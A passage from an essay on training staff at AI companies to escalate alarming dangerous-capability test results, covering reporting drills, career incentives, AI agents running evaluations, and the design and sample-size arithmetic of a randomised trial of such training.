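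When the model gets into six of the ten practice computers, Ravi sends the officer the two scores, the model version and a note that he hasn't ruled out a faulty test. He copies in his manager. The officer must reply by the next morning and has the authority to hold the release.

The testers then build five new practice computers that the model can't have seen, and the model breaks into three of them. The company decides to offer the feature only to customers whose identity it has checked, and launches nine days late.

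If the model had got into none of the five, the high score would probably have come from leaked solutions, and the company would have lost a day or two. Ravi would still have been right to ask for a check, given the evidence he had, so the officer should thank him in that case too. Otherwise, Ravi may not send the next report.

The drill gave Ravi someone to send his report to, a form that fit his problem and a manager who had already agreed to listen. It didn't teach him that a score of six was worrying. If he had taken the score as good news, he would have seen nothing to report, so a company should combine drills with practice on cases.

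Many employees would still worry about their careers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that whistleblowing harmed the person's career prospects in 43% to 57% of cases. Only 13% of the whistleblowers had reported anonymously. A sceptic could conclude that incentives will outweigh any training.

The best reply is that Ravi is sending a test result to a colleague whose job is to receive it, so he is not a whistleblower in this sense. The 30 cases also came from public lists of notable ones, which probably contain more bitter disputes than usual. Rehearsal makes sending such a result more routine, and a company can reduce the remaining risk to the sender by rewarding careful reports and not paying launch bonuses to the people who run the tests.

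But small penalties are hard to prevent. Another insider quoted in the campaign expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels. The company's incentives matter more than Ravi's. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and it leaves the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate to the chief executive and the responsible officer. Even if training leads engineers to raise a concern with people like these, it can't make them delay a profitable release.

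### When agents run the tests

Training people may also matter less as AI agents do more of the research. Ravi, for example, may see only a one-line summary of the ten break-ins. Anthropic's policy already requires risk reports to cover models that the company uses internally for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

The best reply is that people still decide what the agents must flag and whether to release the model, so each of their decisions matters more. Training could concentrate on those people, who could practise writing instructions for flagging results. Drills could test whether they notice an alarming score hidden on page nine of an agent's summary. An agent, which has no reference or promotion at stake, could also send such a score straight to the safety officer.

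The reply weakens as the work speeds up. A person can read one summary carefully but not five hundred, and drills won't help engineers report results that never reached them. Companies would then depend mainly on automatic limits and independent checks of the agents' records, and training would be useful for the few people who run those checks.

### A trial with test cases in normal work

AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees, has developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at six leading AI companies. It covers barriers to speaking up and how companies handle concerns. The answers could help companies design better drills, but finding out whether a drill makes anyone more likely to report would take a test such as a randomised trial.

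Several companies would need to take part. Staff would agree that invented test results might appear in their work without warning during the following year. Anyone could decline before learning which group their team was in. A trial supervisor would watch each case and withdraw the invented results before they could affect a real release.

The companies would then assign whole teams at random, half to a lecture and half to the same lecture plus a discussion with their manager and a rehearsal of the reporting channel. Schmutz, Grande and Sax made a similar comparison with anaesthesia teams, described in *Selected Abstracts from the 27th Annual Meeting of the Society in Europe* (2022). One group received information on hygiene, and the other the same information plus practice in speaking up, while a doctor who was in on the experiment broke minor hygiene rules.

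A few weeks after the training, each engineer would come across a result like Ravi's. The trial would count how many engineers reported it within two working days to someone with the authority to pause or review the work. Colleagues might warn one another about the test, which is also a problem in phishing research. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), no participant received the same fake e-mail twice, and the researchers grouped participants so that members of one department were less likely to compare notes. The AI trial has to keep teams together, so it should give their members different cases in different weeks.

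The number of people needed depends on how large an effect the companies want to detect. Suppose 20% of engineers would escalate after a lecture alone and 40% after the rehearsal. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, which puts the number 1.96 into the formula. They also usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power, which adds 0.84. The variation in a yes-or-no outcome is the share who say yes times the share who say no, so it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in one group and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 in the other. The number of people in each group is then

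(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.24) ÷ (0.40 − 0.20)² = 78.4,

or 79 after rounding up.

That would be enough if the engineers had nothing to do with one another. The within-team correlation measures how much members of a team behave alike, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical behaviour. With teams of six and a correlation of 0.1, the sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (6 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.5.

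Multiplying 78.4 by 1.5 gives 117.6, which rounds up to 118 people per group. With six people per team, each group needs 20 teams, so the whole trial needs 40 teams and 240 people.

The correlation is a guess, and if managers influence their teams strongly enough to make it 0.3, each group would need 33 teams. The trial could also miss a smaller benefit. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take 73 teams per group even at a correlation of 0.1, more than most companies could supply alone.

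The companies should repeat the test after a year with a different kind of case, since knowledge from security courses often fades within months. Some people will have left by then, and if a quarter have, each group will need to have started with 24 teams to keep the same statistical power. Testing the newcomers too would show whether teams pass the habit on to people who never attended the drill.

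The trial also has to measure false alarms, so every engineer should receive a harmless unexpected result as well as a worrying one. As an invented example, suppose a company sees 1,000 unexpected results in a year and 20 of them are dangerous. If engineers escalate 20% of the dangerous results and 5% of the rest, the safety officer gets four real warnings and 49 false ones. Training that doubles only the escalation rate for dangerous results produces eight real warnings and 49 false ones. Training that makes everyone nervous might double both rates, producing eight real warnings and 98 false ones, and the officer may soon stop reading them carefully. A trial without harmless cases couldn't distinguish between these two outcomes.

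Staff who know about the trial may be unusually alert, but this applies to both groups. A more serious danger is that someone will dismiss a real result as a test. The companies should tell everyone to report anything suspicious even if they think it is a test, and the supervisors should confirm quickly whether a result is real. If the rehearsed teams escalate no more often than the others, companies would do better to spend the money on having someone outside the team read every hazardous test result before a release.
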